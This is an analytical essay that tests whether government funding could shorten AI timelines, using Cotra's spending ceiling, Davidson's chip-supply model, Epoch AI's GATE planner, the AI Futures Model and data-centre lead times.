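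Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to a single training run, so the industry's capital spending, which is equivalent to 3% of US GDP, does not show that the ceiling has been passed. Grok 3's estimated cost was about 0.002% of GDP, and a run would have to cost over 500 times as much to reach 1%. Nobody has yet tested whether a company or a government would pay that much.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Cotra's forecast and a later model by Tom Davidson. It concludes that both were close on willingness to spend and the price of compute but far too pessimistic about how quickly methods would improve. Better methods tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, instead of raising it by about 30% as forecast. The review draws on a 2025 update by John Crox, who put recent figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's model, which moved its forecast for human-level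 AI from the early 2040s to 2030.

That verdict is fair on the level of spending in 2025 but too generous on its growth. A cost that doubles every 2 to 2.5 years rises by 32% to 41% a year, whereas Epoch AI finds that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. Cotra's inputs imply that effective compute would grow about 2.3-fold a year, while Astral Codex Ten puts the actual rate at 10.7-fold. Better methods account for a little over half of that gap, and faster growth in compute accounts for the rest.

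All of that extra growth came from companies. A forecaster in 2020 could have been more accurate without predicting a national project, because the larger error was underestimating how much private investors would spend.

### Tripling the ceiling

Suppose a government promises to pay for a training run that costs up to 3% of GDP, three times Cotra's limit, and nothing else in the model changes. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. At 3% growth it reaches $24.3 trillion in 2025, and 1% of that is $243 billion. Spending starts at $1 billion and doubles every two years, so after t years it meets the old ceiling when:

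2^(t/2) = 243 × 1.03^t

The solution is t = 17.3, or 2042. With 729 in place of 243, spending reaches the higher ceiling after 20.8 years, near the end of 2045. The two versions of the model are identical until 2042. For the next three and a half years, spending keeps doubling under the higher ceiling and grows with GDP under the lower one. After that, spending is three times as high under the higher ceiling.

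Three times the spending doesn't bring AI forward by three and a half years, because compute gets cheaper and methods improve in both versions. Once spending has reached its ceiling, effective compute still grows about 1.8-fold a year. The lower-ceiling version therefore catches up with a threefold difference in ln 3 ÷ ln 1.8, or a little under two years. The same calculation gives different dates for other assumptions about spending:

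| Cost of the largest run | Reaches 1% of GDP | Reaches 3% of GDP | Most that the higher ceiling can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2 years | 2042 | 2046 | 1.9 years |
| $1 billion in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years | 2047 | 2052 | 1.9 years |
| $560 million in 2025, growing 3.5-fold a year | 2030 | 2031 | 9 months |
| $35 million in 2024, doubling every 8.4 years | about 2190 | about 2210 | nothing this century |

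The ceiling is too far away to matter when growth is slow. Fast growth brings spending to the ceiling soon, but everything else is also improving so quickly that three times the money saves only a few months. The row with 3.5-fold growth uses the recent threefold yearly improvement in methods and Epoch AI's 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar. That row is also physically implausible, because a run costing 1% of GDP in 2030 would need a cluster worth perhaps $3 trillion, which nobody could build by then.

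In these calculations, spending grows at its full rate until it reaches the ceiling. In Cotra's version, growth slows gradually as spending nears the ceiling, so a higher ceiling would begin to have a small effect somewhat earlier.

Other changes to the ceiling would also have modest effects. Basing it on world output would bring milestones forward by at most 2.4 years. Lowering it to 0.4% of GDP would delay milestones forecast for the 2040s or later by up to 19 months.

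A small change in the growth rate of spending affects timelines more, and sooner, than a large change in the spending ceiling. If spending doubled every 2 years instead of every 2.5, a milestone due in 2042 would arrive about 16 months earlier, whereas tripling the ceiling would not change its date. A government that wanted to shorten timelines would therefore do better to increase spending now than to promise an enormous sum for a later training run.

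### Davidson's model and the limit on chip production

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of intellectual work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson's best guess is that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his median estimate for the time required is three years.

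In the model, the pace of investment changes when governments, militaries and technology companies "wake up" to what AI is worth. Before that, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, only a few risk-tolerant investors pay for training. Afterwards, demand for chips exceeds supply, so the pace depends on chip production. Davidson guesses that world output of AI chips would then grow by about 25% a year. The guess rests on loose comparisons, such as TSMC's growth, the time it takes to build a chip factory, and munitions production in the Second World War.

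The largest training run can grow much faster than total chip production for a while, because it starts with a small share of the world's chips. Davidson expects that share to roughly double each year until it reaches about 10%. Together with rising production, this makes the largest run's chip supply grow about 2.6-fold a year at first. Once the share stops rising, growth falls to 25% a year.

The model still caps spending on compute, at 10% of world output. The largest training run could therefore take 1% of world output, about four times Cotra's limit. In the model, human-level AI usually arrives before spending reaches the cap.

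Davidson counts governments among those who wake up to AI's potential but gives them no separate budget. When chip production is the limit, a new buyer with $100 billion mostly takes chips from other buyers. The model leaves out the price increase this buyer would cause. A government could still matter by waking up earlier than companies, or by paying for chip factories before companies wanted them.

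A government could also gather the chips. Davidson describes one large buyer using most of a year's output from TSMC or Nvidia for a training run 100 times larger than any before, which would compress several years of growth into one. A government with a priority order could be that buyer. The jump would be smaller if companies had already put a large share of their chips into single runs. In late 2026 they probably hadn't, since most of Anthropic's models that year needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

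Davidson's estimate of growth in chip spending was too low. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales and performance per dollar imply that spending has grown by about 68% a year, and Davidson would have been surprised by anything above roughly 50%. Part of the growth came from factories switching from other chips to AI chips, which can't continue once AI chips make up most of their output.

### A planner in place of investors

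Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model represents the whole economy and has no spending ceiling or wake-up date. In the model, AI systems do a growing share of the work, and part of what they produce pays for more AI. A "social planner" decides how much to invest and how to use the compute, aiming to make a typical household as well off as possible over its lifetime.

The planner is a standard device in economics and doesn't represent a government. It has no voters or rivals, doesn't have to raise taxes or borrow, and knows how the modelled economy works. In a 2025 article on the pace of scaling, Epoch AI reports that the best choice in the model was to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, which is more than a fifth of world output. Epoch AI calls this result dubious.

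The planner in GATE already invests the ideal amount, so public money can't improve on its choice, and the model can't help estimate what a real government would add. If GATE's result is right, there is a reason for public spending, because actual investors spend a small fraction of the optimal $25 trillion. But the optimum is so large mainly because the planner faces little uncertainty about returns, and a government would know no more about them than investors do.

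### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate all of an AI developer's coding. It has no ceiling on spending either. The forecasters enter projections of the leading developer's compute and staff. They expect both to grow more slowly in the coming years as developers run into limits on chips, energy, recruitment and investment.

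The group's median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers became the end of 2031, about five years later than in its previous model. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one of those five years, and a less optimistic view of how much AI would speed up its own development before then accounted for about two.

The forecasting model includes no government spending. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group said its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any government action to slow it. In the same update, the group began simulating the training of the leading AI model, partly to test policies that would reduce developers' compute. The forecasting model is therefore better suited to studying government restrictions on AI than government funding, although a user could represent public funding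 by raising the amount of compute assumed over time.

That path may already be too low, because the group had not changed it since December 2025 and one of the three forecasters reported becoming more optimistic about capital spending since then. In the same update, the group estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, its 2025 scenario. At 75% of that pace, AI would take over all of a leading developer's coding in mid-2027. Even a government that approved a project at the start of 2027 would have no large new data centres by then.

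AI 2027 did give one government a central role. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that China will combine its roughly 12% of the world's AI compute into a single national effort. The state would gain by pooling chips, while its share of the world total would stay the same. The group had seen no sign of such a merger by mid-2026. The forecast also projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25-fold and the company's share of it grows 1.5-fold.

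Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws on the group's work, predicts a sharp slowdown in the growth of the world's AI compute, from 3.4-fold a year in the past to 2.2-fold now and 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips. Some of the slowdown so far may not be real, because the 3.4 is the same as AI 2027's figure for one company, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. The prediction for 2031 doesn't depend on the comparison with past growth.

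If growth did fall to 1.25-fold a year, doubling a developer's compute would put it three years ahead of schedule, compared with six months when compute grows fourfold a year. Time horizons would also lengthen more slowly; in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, their growth slows in proportion to compute growth. But if a shortage of chip-making machines caused the slowdown, a government would find it very hard to obtain additional chips at any price. Public money would save years only if it had paid for more machines and factories well before 2031, or if growth had slowed because investors lost confidence.

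### Lead times and cautious investors

In the same 2025 article, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly even if everyone still wanted more of it. Larger projects take longer to build, which lengthens the lead time, the period between planning a project and having a working AI product from it. Investors also want to see results from one project before they pay for a much larger one.

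| What the developer has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

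On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so most of the five-year delay comes from assuming that the waits accumulate from one round of investment to the next. The length of each wait is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the article the central figure seems to be eight months per tenfold increase, and Epoch AI considers four months plausible.

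The argument is about a developer's total compute. A single training run can keep growing for a year or two after growth in that total slows, if the developer gives a larger share of its chips to training.

The slowdown had not appeared by late 2026. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. Some lead times also turned out shorter than Epoch AI had expected. In 2025 it thought Meta's Hyperion data centre would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. The computing capacity it now expects there by January 2028 would need more than 2 gigawatts if Hyperion uses as much power per unit of computing capacity as the largest existing site.

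A government could compensate for investors' caution more easily than it could shorten construction times. Investors hesitate because a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much and might earn nothing. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. A government doesn't need a financial return, so it could commit to a very large project without waiting for results from a smaller one.

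Suppose a company spends two and a half years building $30 billion worth of compute, checks whether it is profitable, and only then orders $300 billion worth, which takes another four and a half years because it needs a new chip factory. A government that ordered the larger amount at the start would have it in four and a half years instead of seven. But it would have to choose its chips and buildings before learning anything from the smaller project, and it would lose ten times as much if the approach failed.

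Legislatures can be cautious too. Congress votes on most projects every year and can cancel them partway, as it did with the Superconducting Super Collider. A government would save the two and a half years only if it signed contracts that a later legislature couldn't easily cancel.

Construction would be harder to speed up. Epoch AI says that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten lead times by spending heavily at the start, and that developers can apply for permits before they have funding. A government could also build the chip factory, power plant and data centre at the same time. But each would still take years, and Epoch AI doubts that anyone could shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown.

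Companies in 2026 were ordering new projects before earlier ones had paid off. Anthropic and Nvidia had both committed to very large purchases years ahead. A government that placed early orders in that market would save much less than two and a half years. It would save more time if a slump made companies go back to waiting for each project to pay off before ordering the next.
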